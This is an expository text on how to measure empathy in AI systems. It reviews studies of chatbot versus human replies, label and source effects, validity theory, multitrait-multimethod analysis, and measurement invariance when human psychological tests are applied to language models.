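If length explains only part of the advantage, the wording probably explains some of the rest. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) took 65 questions from Ayers and colleagues' collection, each with a physician's answer and ChatGPT's. Eleven research assistants, who didn't know that a chatbot had written any of the answers, coded them for 13 features on a scale from 1 to 3. ChatGPT's answers contained more validation of feelings (1.81 against 1.19), more reassurance and more signs of active listening than the physicians' answers. The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed (1.11 for ChatGPT and 2.42 for the physicians). Short answers are likely to seem hurried, so this rating probably reflects length as well as style.

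Gueorguieva and colleagues examined not only which features appear but also their order. They defined ten *tactics* that coders can identify in a text:

- expressing one's own reaction ("I'm so sorry to hear that")
- validating the person's feelings
- paraphrasing what they said
- encouraging them
- helping them see the situation differently
- giving information
- giving advice
- disclosing a similar experience
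- offering help
- asking questions

Annotators marked the tactics phrase by phrase, which turned each reply into a sequence of letters, such as P for paraphrasing and V for validation. The researchers then searched for a pattern that matched as many replies, and as much of each reply, as possible.

The template often begins with an expression of sympathy. Paraphrasing and validation follow, in any order and any number of times, sometimes with a word of encouragement. Blocks of advice, information and further paraphrasing then alternate with blocks of validation, encouragement or a new way to see the problem. The template matched 83% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 85% of Llama 3.1's and 90% of Qwen2.5's, and it covered 85% to 92% of the content of the replies it matched. It matched 40% of the human replies.

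Gueorguieva and colleagues had built the template from these replies, so they tested it on new ones. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 replied to 1,000 other posts, and the template matched between 60% and 83% of their replies. It matched 6% of Reddit users' replies to the same posts.

The template is fairly loose. It allows seven of the ten tactics in a fairly flexible order, and excludes personal disclosures, offers of help and questions. The models in the first study never disclosed a personal experience, while Reddit users did in 68% of their replies. These disclosures alone probably explain why many of the human replies didn't match the template. People with a background in psychology matched it much more often than Reddit users did, so the human rate also depends on who is writing.

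Whether a well-liked template is evidence for or against empathy depends on which kind of empathy the test targets. If a definition of expressed empathy counts validation and paraphrasing, replies that contain them express empathy, however predictable they are. Human counsellors learn routines too, and nobody concludes that their clients were wrong to feel better. The template's other main ingredient is advice, and in the Lend an Ear experiment, unsolicited advice counted against a speaker, so the same template could earn a mixed score under that rule.

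Matching the template is very little evidence of cognitive empathy. The template specifies where a paraphrase goes in the reply but doesn't require it to be accurate, so the mistaken "You must be over the moon" fits as well as the accurate "You're lonely without him".

Gueorguieva and colleagues also see the template as evidence against empathy. They argue that a system that responds to every kind of trouble in the same way must be ignoring something about the situation. This inference is reasonable for the structure of the replies, but their content did vary, and the researchers stress that the models often referred back to what the person had written. They also expect readers to notice the template only after several interactions, so people who rate a few isolated replies may find a system more empathic than its regular users do.

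Their research doesn't show that the template caused the higher ratings, because the models' replies also differed from the human ones in other ways. To test this, researchers could rewrite human replies to fit the template and model replies to break it, while preserving what each says about the person's feelings. If replies that fit the template were rated higher whether a human or a model wrote the original, style would be the likely cause.

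### The same kind of text under two labels

A *label effect* is the difference in ratings caused by what readers are told about who wrote a text. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by an AI system, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written.

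Each participant received a reply to their own story, so the texts under the two labels were not identical. But the same model wrote them from the same instructions, and participants were randomly assigned a label, so on average only the label differed. In the first study, which used GPT-4, the label's effect was 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025) repeated that study with 272 participants and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, and found an effect of 0.47 standard deviations.

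Rubin and colleagues found the effect across reply lengths and models, but it depended on what the reply emphasised. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated replies that focused on understanding nearly the same under both labels. The gap appeared when replies focused on sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. This makes sense if people accept that software can understand a feeling but doubt that it can share one.

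### Crossing source and label

Every reply in those studies came from an AI system, so the studies couldn't measure the *source effect*, the difference in ratings caused by who actually wrote a text. In a *crossed design*, researchers show both human and AI text under each label, so they can measure the source and label effects separately.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used 100 pieces of advice for a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half of them, and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 wrote the other half. In the first experiment, each of 641 participants rated five texts, which all had a human label, all had an AI label or all had no label. One item, on whether the author seemed to detect the other person's emotional state, measured perceived cognitive empathy. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to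 5, were as follows.

| | Human label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 3.58 | 3.54 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 text | 4.18 | 3.98 | 0.20 |
| **Source effect** | 0.60 | 0.44 | |

Subtracting down each column gives the source effect. GPT-4's text scored 0.60 points higher than human text under the human label and 0.44 higher under the AI label, an average of 0.52. Subtracting across each row gives the label effect. It was 0.04 points for human text and 0.20 for GPT-4's text, an average of 0.12. In these data, the actual author affected ratings more than four times as much as the stated author.

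The label seems to have mattered more for GPT-4's text, by 0.16 points. This is called an *interaction*, because the size of one effect depends on the other. The test for it, which also included the group without a label, gave a p-value of 0.034. That is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if no real interaction existed. Festor and colleagues required a value below 0.01, so they didn't treat it as significant. The pattern reversed in a second experiment with 500 participants, where the label effect was 0.28 points for human text and 0.09 for GPT-4's text.

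The table also shows that comparing only honestly labelled texts understates the source effect. Under their true labels, GPT-4's text scored 3.98 and human text 3.58. The difference of 0.40 is the average source effect, 0.52, minus the average label effect, 0.12. If the two effects were equal, they would cancel and the researcher would see no difference. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes a similar result from an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak. AI replies made people feel more heard in general, but human and AI replies did equally well when both carried accurate labels.

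Ruben and colleagues used a crossed design for the medical answers, varying both who had written an answer and who participants thought had written it. Each of 1,454 participants read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 when participants thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. The physicians' answers averaged 2.58 and 2.33, respectively. The source effect was about 1.0 point and the label effect about 0.3, with no sign of an interaction. The large source effect is unsurprising because the answers came from Ayers and colleagues' collection, in which ChatGPT's were longer than the physicians'.

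### Why the label experiments disagree

Festor and colleagues conclude that their results challenge earlier reports of a bias against text with an AI label. In their first experiment, the label had no significant effect on ratings of overall quality or of cognitive, emotional or motivational empathy. In the second, it significantly affected ratings of overall quality and emotional empathy. They found much less of an effect than Rubin and colleagues did.

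Much of the disagreement comes from the strict significance threshold. With the more common threshold of 0.05, all four label effects in the second experiment would have been significant. Across both experiments, the average rating was higher under the human label than under the AI label in all 16 comparisons, one for each rating and kind of text. These comparisons aren't independent, because the same people gave all four ratings, but the data still fit a small label effect better than none. The effect on emotional empathy in the second experiment was 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in Rubin and colleagues' first study.

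Another possible reason is that Rubin and colleagues' participants received the responses themselves, whereas those of Festor and colleagues read advice meant for somebody else. People may care more about who is listening when the problem is their own. But the participants who read the medical answers were also third parties, and they showed a clear label effect, so being a third party may weaken the effect but doesn't reliably remove it.

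The choice of texts may also matter. Festor and colleagues took theirs from a larger collection whose writers, both human and AI, had been told to sound human. They then selected the 50 human and 50 AI texts that earlier readers had found most human. This made the two sets more alike, but it also removed much of the artificial style that might normally trigger a bias against AI. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how an AI label affects ratings of a typical chatbot reply.

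Exclusions can also distort the comparison. In the first experiment, Festor and colleagues removed 288 of 931 participants because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions, including the stated author. Leaving them in would have diluted the label effect, but removing people after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept 1,454, of whom 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. If the groups started out equal in size, far more people failed the checks under the chatbot label, and those who remained may not be typical.

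The many failures in Festor and colleagues' first experiment also suggest that the label was easy to miss. In the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. The average gap between the labels, across all four ratings and both kinds of text, rose from 0.14 to 0.25 points. Chance could explain some of that increase, but the size of a label effect plausibly depends on how often readers see the label.

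### Controls to write into the specification

A specification should first require blinding, so that raters don't know who wrote each text. Names and phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" should be removed, but raters can still guess the source. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants gave replies labelled as human lower ratings if they suspected that AI had helped to write them. Raters should therefore be asked who they think wrote each text, after they have rated it. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025), 30 raters made such guesses, and the replies that seemed most obviously artificial still scored well against human ones.

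When a study tests the effect of labels, the specification should require a crossed design, in which every text appears under every label. It should state the exact wording of the label, how often readers see it and how the study handles participants who forget it. Researchers should report exclusions separately for each label and repeat the analysis with everyone included. They should also set the significance threshold in advance and report the size of every effect, whether or not the effect is significant.

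To control for length, researchers should pair texts with similar word counts, but also report ratings of the original, unmatched texts. Matching tests whether one writer expresses more empathy in the same space, but the unmatched texts are the replies people would actually receive. A test also needs many texts from each source, since three matched transcripts can't represent all therapists or all the replies a model might write.

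For style, the specification should call for several paraphrases of each reply that keep its claims about the person's feelings but change the tone, order and stock phrases. People who did not write the paraphrases should check that the meaning is unchanged. If a language model writes them, it may turn every reply into the familiar template and remove the difference the researchers want to study.

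How researchers should treat these effects depends on what they want to measure. Suppose a clinic plans to send GPT-4's replies with an honest AI label and wants to know how much cognitive empathy its patients will perceive. If the patients reacted like the participants in Festor and colleagues' first experiment, the rating would be 3.98, not the 4.18 that the same text received under a human label. The 0.20-point difference belongs in the clinic's result because its patients will see the label too. For a researcher who wants to measure the empathy expressed in the text, the same difference is error, because the label doesn't change the text.

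## Evidence that a score reflects the property

Controlling for length, style and labels rules out some other explanations of an empathy score, but it doesn't establish that the score reflects empathy. Since the 1950s, psychologists have developed several accounts of what would establish that. These accounts lead to similar practice for most tests of people, but they can lead to different conclusions about a system trained to sound empathic.

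### A network of predictions

An employer who uses a block-stacking test to choose assembly workers can check the scores against the workers' later output without needing to know what the test measures. Researchers have no comparable outcome against which to check empathy scores. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases like this, where researchers accept no single outcome or set of tasks as a complete definition of the property.

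They held that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of laws connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe. The laws may be statistical, and at least some must involve observations. A tester uses the network to predict how scores should behave and then collects data to see whether they do. For cognitive empathy in AI systems, a small network might contain these predictions:

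- Systems with higher scores identify feelings more accurately in messages that the tester hasn't used before.
- Deleting the sentence that reveals the writer's feeling lowers the score.
- Asking the system for a curter style leaves the score unchanged.
- Scores have only a weak relation to skill at arithmetic.

A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but the fault could be in the test, the comparison measure or the theory. Confirmed predictions make the interpretation more credible without proving it. People who use the test must also accept roughly the same network, because someone who thinks empathy requires sharing a feeling could accept all four results and still deny that the test measures empathy.

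Besides correlations, Cronbach and Meehl recommended experiments that try to change the property and studies of how test-takers arrive at their answers. In one of their examples, coaching raises a pupil's test score. The score should rise if the pupil's thinking at school also improves, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Further training of a language model is a kind of coaching. If a developer trains a model on thousands of condolence letters, and its empathy rating rises while its accuracy on unfamiliar messages stays the same, the increase reflects something other than cognitive empathy.

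In an early type of "empathy" test, a judge observed someone briefly and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge perceived people in general, so a high score wasn't evidence of skill at reading a particular person.

An AI system can get many answers right on a test of empathy without using the messages it is given. Suppose 100 people write about a relative who has moved away, and 60 of them report feeling lonely. A model asked to name each writer's feeling can score 60% by always answering "lonely". To detect this, the tester can shuffle the answer key, so that each answer is compared with the feeling of a different writer. The model that always answers "lonely" still scores 60%, whereas a model that uses the details of each message should score lower than it did with the correct key.

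When a test is new, there may be no trustworthy measure to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl used the history of the thermometer to show how this problem can be solved. People first took thermometers seriously because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They came to trust thermometers over touch because the readings were more consistent and revealed regularities, such as stable melting points. Observer ratings could similarly help to get a test of AI empathy started, and a better test might later show that the observers were wrong. But to justify trusting it over the observers, the test would have to reveal regularities that their ratings couldn't.

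### An argument for each use

Messick included this kind of evidence in a broader theory and described two ways a test can fail. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test is too narrow. For example, a test containing only messages from bereaved people would not measure whether a system recognises envy, relief or embarrassment. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that the scores also reflect other properties, for example when warm phrasing raises a score for cognitive empathy. Fixing one fault can worsen the other. Long, realistic conversations would cover more feelings than short messages, but they would also favour systems that keep better track of long texts.

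*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) recommended writing out every step of the reasoning from responses to conclusions, with its assumptions, and then judging whether the reasoning is complete, coherent and plausible. A clinic choosing a chatbot for anxious patients might write out the following argument.

| Step in the argument | Assumption to check |
|---|---|
| From the chatbot's answers to a score | The scorer applies the rule correctly |
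| From the score on 200 messages to the score on all similar messages | The sample is representative, and repeated runs agree |
| From that general score to an ability to recognise feelings | Style, guessing and memorised answers don't explain the score |
| From the ability to behaviour with the clinic's patients | The patients write like the people who supplied the test messages |
| From that behaviour to a decision to use the chatbot | Recognising feelings helps patients, and mistakes do little harm |

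Strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another. Perfect agreement among scorers supports only the first step, and proof that patients like the chatbot helps support the last step but not the third. A researcher who claims only that the chatbot can recognise feelings needs evidence for just the first three steps.

Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that support for a score's meaning and support for its use are incompatible concerns that shouldn't both be called "validity". The clinic needs both kinds of support, whatever they are called.

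### A property that causes the score

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. It concludes that validation research should study how the property affects the scores, rather than how the property relates to other properties.

A correlation alone can't meet this requirement. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is invalid either. If ten systems are equally good at recognising feelings, two valid tests will give them nearly equal scores, and the small remaining differences will be random, so the correlation between the tests will be close to zero.

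This causal definition suits an ability to work out what someone feels better than it suits expressed empathy. A total such as "validations plus paraphrases minus unsolicited advice" is more like a cost-of-living index than a measurement of a hidden cause. A researcher can check whether coders counted each feature correctly, but which features belong in the total is a matter of definition. Affective empathy has not been shown to meet the first condition, because nobody has established that language models share feelings.

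A test could satisfy a network of correlations and still fail the causal requirement. In an invented case, a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each trained on more kind-sounding replies than the last. Versions with more of this training get higher empathy ratings, describe themselves as more caring, insult users less often and receive more thanks. Their arithmetic skill is unrelated to the ratings. A psychologist's network for empathy could easily have predicted all these results.

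Yet the 20 versions might be equally good at working out what a writer feels. If so, differences in cognitive empathy can't have caused the differences in ratings. Training in style caused the ratings to differ, and it also produced the thanks and the caring self-descriptions. The ratings would then not be a valid measure of cognitive empathy, even though every predicted correlation appeared.

Defenders of Cronbach and Meehl can reply that this network made too few predictions. It made none about accuracy on messages with misleading wording, and testing one would have exposed the problem. The reply is fair, since Cronbach and Meehl did ask for experiments and studies of process. But it also suggests that a match between predictions and data matters mainly as evidence of what produces the scores. A network with few predictions can also fit several constructs, since the results for the 20 versions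 would fit politeness as well as empathy.

One objection to the causal definition is that nobody can directly observe an ability raising a score. Researchers have to infer the causal link from correlations, experiments and studies of process, so the definition specifies what must be true but not how to find out. Its supporters accept this, but they distinguish between an instrument being valid and researchers showing that it is, just as a patient can have a fever even if no doctor is available to check.

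In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues also defend a causal concept of validity limited to measurement, and argue that it can improve how psychologists validate tests. On this view, a test's validity doesn't depend on whether a clinic should use the chatbot, whereas Messick and Kane would include that decision in the evaluation.

The causal requirement matters more for AI systems than for people because training on raters' preferences can produce the expected correlations without the property. A specification should therefore state what in the system is meant to raise the score and describe a result that would disprove this explanation.

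### Two properties and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised a practical way to check some of these claims. They assumed that every score reflects both a property and the method used to measure it. For example, a rater who likes a reply may rate it higher on every quality, and a multiple-choice score partly reflects skill at multiple choice. Researchers can't separate the property from the method if they use only one method, so Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two properties by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

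*Convergent validity* requires different methods of measuring the same property to agree, and *discriminant validity* requires measures of different properties not to agree too closely. A test that claims to measure something new can fail because it correlates too highly with an existing test of something else.

In this invented example, observers read replies from 60 AI systems and rate how well each system recognises the writer's feeling and, separately, how fluent its replies are. Each system also does two tasks with right answers. In one, it picks the feeling that the writer of a message reported. In the other, it picks the correct sentence from pairs in which one contains a language error. The numbers in the table are also invented.

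| | Empathy, rated | Fluency, rated | Empathy, task | Fluency, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Empathy, rated** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Fluency, rated** | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| **Empathy, task** | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| **Fluency, task** | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.85) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, and the others are correlations between different measures.

Convergence is poor for empathy, with a correlation of 0.30, and better for fluency, at 0.60. Random error isn't the main reason for the low empathy correlation, since correcting for it raises the figure only to 0.34.

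Discrimination requires that two measures of the same property correlate more strongly than measures that share neither property nor method. Fluency passes because its two measures correlate at 0.60, compared with 0.55 and 0.25 for the pairs that share neither. Empathy fails because the empathy ratings correlate at 0.55 with the fluency task, which tests grammar, but at only 0.30 with the empathy task, which tests recognition of feelings.

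The ratings also show a *method effect*. Empathy and fluency correlate at 0.80 when observers rate both, but at 0.55 or 0.25 when one is rated and the other is measured by a task. The observers may have formed one overall impression of each system and used it for both ratings. The two tasks show no clear method effect, since they correlate at 0.35, which is between the two mixed-method correlations.

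Campbell and Fiske also recommended checking whether the properties relate to one another in the same pattern under every method. This check requires at least three properties, and warmth would be an obvious one to add.

With a better instrument, the two empathy measures might correlate at 0.70, the two ratings at 0.35, and measures that share neither property nor method at 0.20. This would be good evidence that the empathy ratings and the task track something specific in common, but it wouldn't prove that recognising feelings caused the ratings.

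Real data can look as bad as the invented table. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, which used classmates' ratings and a word-association test to measure traits such as courtesy and honesty. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but scores for the same trait from the two methods correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

A social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 is a classic example of failed discrimination. Its subtest on recognising mental states correlated at 0.47 with a vocabulary test, but at only 0.23 and 0.31 with two other subtests of social intelligence. A test that doesn't separate recognising mental states from knowing words would be especially misleading for language models, which are very good with words.

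The methods also need to be as independent as possible. Campbell and Fiske described reliability and validity as regions on a continuum, from agreement between nearly identical methods to agreement between very different ones. Two panels of raters who read the same replies and answer the same question are close to the reliability end. Their agreement does little to rule out the possibility that both panels are responding to fluency.

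Using the matrix for AI systems raises two further difficulties. Larger or newer systems may be better at nearly everything, which would make measures of different abilities correlate across systems. The number of suitable systems is also limited. Even with 60 independent systems, a correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.51, and 60 versions of six models would provide much less information. Researchers can partly avoid both problems by changing one property at a time within a single system, for example by making its replies less fluent and checking whether the empathy score falls.

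*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* updates the method by applying Campbell and Fiske's logic to correlations between latent variables, which are estimates of the properties behind several items. These estimates account for random error in the items, which helps because a noisy test can make another test's method effect look larger than it is. Using latent variables doesn't make related versions of a model independent, however.

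### How human empathy scales perform

Empathy questionnaires designed for people don't set a high standard for this kind of evidence. Researchers gave 182 people the four scales of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index and the 1969 Hogan Empathy Scale. Each scale had its own pattern of correlations with empathy-related traits, which roughly matched the scale's description. But none of the five reliably predicted empathy-related abilities.

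With a sample of this size, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but it would probably have detected a correlation of 0.30. The scales may still measure how people see themselves, and some were never meant to measure ability. Psychologists often measure related traits with questionnaires too, so the shared method may explain part of the agreement between scores on the scales and measures of those traits.

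Reviews have found that nearly half of published empathy studies used a measure that didn't precisely match the researchers' own definition of empathy. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown because few researchers test nomological networks, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

Agreement with a human empathy questionnaire is weak evidence that a new AI test measures ability, because the questionnaire may not track ability even in people. Disagreement is equally weak evidence against the test. A set of messages with known answers, which human readers have also attempted, would be a more useful comparison.

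### Defining a counterpart for AI systems

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) applies the causal definition to language models and argues that researchers can't assume these models have human psychological properties. Lin cites, for example, a 2023 study in which ChatGPT scored at expert level on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale. The scores showed that it could produce appropriate language about emotions, but not that it had the capacity for experience that emotional awareness requires in people.

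Lin proposes that researchers define *computational analogues* of human constructs. An analogue keeps the construct's role in a theory but doesn't assume that a model works like a human mind. For instance, an analogue of introspection would be a system's capacity to monitor, control and accurately report its own internal activity, without implying self-awareness. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) also advises researchers to remove wording that applies only to humans, tie their prompts to observable outputs and choose cautious names.

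The proposal avoids treating a model as a person, but an analogue can also be too easy to satisfy. Lin suggests that an analogue of anxiety might involve signs of uncertainty, negative language and hesitation. A system prompt with an instruction to write nervously could produce all three. Lin lists it as an open question what evidence would show that an analogue explains behaviour rather than relabelling patterns in text.

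Cognitive empathy can be defined partly by the role it plays in people. A person estimates how someone feels from what they say or do, and the estimate guides several kinds of behaviour. An analogue in a language model would need an internal state that tracks the writer's feeling across different wordings. That state would have to influence how the model names the feeling, how it replies and what it predicts the writer will do next. It would also have to be separable from fluency and warmth.

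Researchers can look for such a state with *activation patching*, a technique that copies some of the internal values a model computes for one text into its processing of another. For example, a researcher could copy a small set of values from the message by the lonely writer whose brother has moved to Toronto into the model's processing of a closely matched message whose writer feels proud.

If those values represent the model's estimate of the feeling, the model should now identify loneliness, offer comfort instead of congratulations, and predict that the writer will seek company. Its grammar and warmth should change very little, and copying a random set of values of the same size should not have the same effect. If the model only swaps the word "proud" for "lonely", the researcher has probably found values that control word choice rather than an estimate that guides behaviour.

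To connect this state to the test, the researcher could disrupt it by different amounts. If the empathy score falls further as the disruption grows, while fluency scores stay the same, that is good evidence that the state affects the empathy score. Repeating the experiment with new messages, other models and different answer formats would show how far the result generalises. These experiments would not establish that the model shares the writer's feelings.

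Under Lin's workflow, researchers who describe a model's behaviour in psychological terms need evidence of reliability, internal structure, response processes and relations to other measures. They need to intervene inside the model only if they present it as an account of how human cognition works. This standard is reasonable for a claim that a model's behaviour fits a pattern called cognitive empathy. But a claim that an ability inside the model causes the pattern also needs causal evidence, even if the researcher makes no claim about human minds.

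Outside researchers often can't access the internal values of commercial models, but they can run experiments on behaviour. Lin describes a test in which Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, outperformed humans and GPT-4 at judging stories about people who commit a faux pas. The model tended to assume that characters didn't know the relevant facts, which happened to be correct. When researchers added stories implying that a character did know, the model failed to adjust.

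## Which system is measured and whether human norms apply

A specification has to name what the score describes, which is less clear for an AI system than for a person. "GPT-4's empathy score" could describe the model's *weights* (the numerical values its developers fixed during training), those weights combined with one system prompt, a character that a prompt tells the model to play, or a single conversation. These can produce different scores. The specification also has to state whether readers may compare the score with human scores, which depends on whether the test works the same way for AI systems and humans.

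### What the score belongs to

The choice determines what a tester keeps the same and what they vary.

| Object of measurement | What the tester keeps the same | What the tester varies |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model version | System prompts, roles, messages and wordings |
| Model with a system prompt | The version and the system prompt | Messages and wordings |
| A role | The version and the character | Messages and ways of describing the character |
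| One conversation | The whole exchange | Only the scorer |

A bereavement charity that plans to run a chatbot with its own system prompt needs a score for the model with that prompt, because a score for the weights would average over instructions the charity will never use. But a developer who wants to know whether a new round of training improved the model in general needs that average.

The system being measured can also be larger than a model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), an ability missing from a bare model may appear once developers add a *harness*, the software that builds its prompts, stores information and connects it to tools. In one of the paper's examples, models coordinated badly in the cooperative card game Hanabi until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Similarly, a companion app might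 recognise loneliness in the message "The flat is very quiet now" because it has stored a note about the writer's brother. That success belongs to the app, because the same model might fail without the note.

### What repeated runs estimate

A language model usually picks each word fragment partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the picks are. Researchers often give a model the same test 10 or 100 times and average the scores. The average estimates how well the model does with that prompt and those settings, but not with other instructions.

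Suppose a system's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between wordings of the instructions, and another 4 points between runs with the same wording. A tester can do 20 runs. If all 20 use one wording, their average has a standard error of about 4.1 points as an estimate of accuracy across wordings, because extra runs don't reduce the error from the choice of wording. Using five wordings with four runs each reduces the standard error to 2.0 points.

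Real data can show the same limit. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the runs from one to 20 raised a reliability index only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Some testers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable fragment of text every time. The resulting consistency can mislead. If a model gives "lonely" a probability of 60% and "sad" 40%, it will answer "lonely" nearly every time, and the score will not show how close the choice was. The computing equipment can also make runs differ even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different texts from 1,000 temperature-zero runs of one large model.

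Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on scenarios about cultural values that each offered two legitimate options. The models' ranking stayed much the same when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, but their scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. A shift of that size could move a system from below a human average to above it without changing its rank among systems. Comparisons with people are therefore more sensitive to the prompt than comparisons between models.

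### How psychologists calibrate a test on people

Many human tests come with *norms*, which show how a person's score compares with other people's. To build such a test, psychologists choose a target population, such as English-speaking adults, and give draft items to a sample of it. They estimate how strongly each item reflects the property being tested, replace weak items, and repeat the process. They often also check the finished test on people whose answers they didn't use to choose the items.

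A score of 60% may be poor on one test and excellent on another, and users need norms to tell which. But norms describe the population that was tested to produce them. If seven-year-olds took a university entrance exam designed for 17-year-olds, their scores would mostly reflect how much of it they could read.

### Measurement invariance

*Measurement invariance* is the condition that members of different groups with the same level of a property have the same distribution of scores. The usual way to examine it starts with a *one-factor model*, in which a single property influences every item. For one item,

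X = α + λξ + ε

or, in words, item score = intercept + loading × property + error. The *intercept* α is the expected score when the property ξ is at zero. The *loading* λ is how much the expected score rises when the property rises by one unit. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer.

Meredith's 1993 definition doesn't depend on this particular equation. It requires that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

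for every possible score, every level y of the property and every group g. F gives the probability of scoring at or below each value. Once we know someone's level of the property, learning which group they belong to should therefore tell us nothing more about their likely score.

Suppose people and AI systems complete a task that measures how well they recognise feelings, scored from 0 to 10. For people, the expected score is 2 + 1 × ability, where 2 is the intercept and 1 is the loading. One set of AI systems saw some of the answers in training, which raises its intercept to 4. Another set has the same advantage, but its answers depend less on ability, so its loading is only 0.5.

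| True ability | People | AI systems with a higher intercept | AI systems with a higher intercept and a lower loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

A system from the first set with an ability of 4 scores 8, and someone using the human norms would conclude that its ability is 6. The error is always two points, so the scores still correctly show how far apart two of these systems are. For the second set, the size and direction of the error depend on ability. Low-ability systems look better than equally able people, and high-ability systems look worse.

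Psychologists distinguish several forms of invariance, each of which adds a requirement:

- *Configural invariance* requires the same items to reflect the same properties in both groups.
- *Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings, so a given difference in ability produces the same difference in scores in both groups.
- *Scalar* or *strong invariance* also requires equal intercepts, which allows researchers to compare the groups' averages.
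- *Strict invariance* also requires the errors to vary by the same amount.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, strict invariance in the one-factor model is the same as Meredith's condition. A researcher needs at least scalar invariance to conclude from a higher average score that AI systems have more of an ability than people. The first set of AI systems in the table meets the metric requirement but not the scalar one.

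Researchers usually test for invariance with *confirmatory factor analysis*, which estimates the loadings and intercepts in each group and checks whether they differ. The method needs test-takers who vary in the property, so researchers studying AI systems have to decide where that variation comes from. They can compare many models, run one model many times, or ask one model to play many people, and each choice defines a different population.

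### The case against transferring human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it was dead.

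Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop constructs and tests specifically for AI systems, for two reasons. First, psychologists calibrated the test on people, so the human factor loadings may not apply to language models. Second, even if the loadings matched, psychologists derived the construct from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives, and the behaviour of language models may vary in other ways. Lin's computational analogues are one proposal for AI-specific constructs and tests.

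One item in the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire, measures open-mindedness by asking people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to a June 2023 version of GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25. With standardised scores, the squared loading is the share of variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation among people and 6% among GPT-4's runs.

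However, this compares differences between people with differences between runs of one model. If GPT-4 had a stable level of open-mindedness, its runs would differ mainly by chance, and even a good item would have a low loading. The answers to 18 of the 60 items were the same in all 100 runs. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They also report that invariance failed when researchers instead created variation by assigning personas or a random first answer.

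*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also reports that when three models took the same questionnaire, their answers didn't form the five groups found in people. The human factor model fitted badly even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable. In a later study of 56 models, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff found that response bias, such as a tendency to agree, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models.

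Translation is another problem, because researchers have found that models' scores on the same scale shift by 5–20% between translations. People fluent in several languages typically get consistent results in each, according to *AIPsychoBench* (2025).

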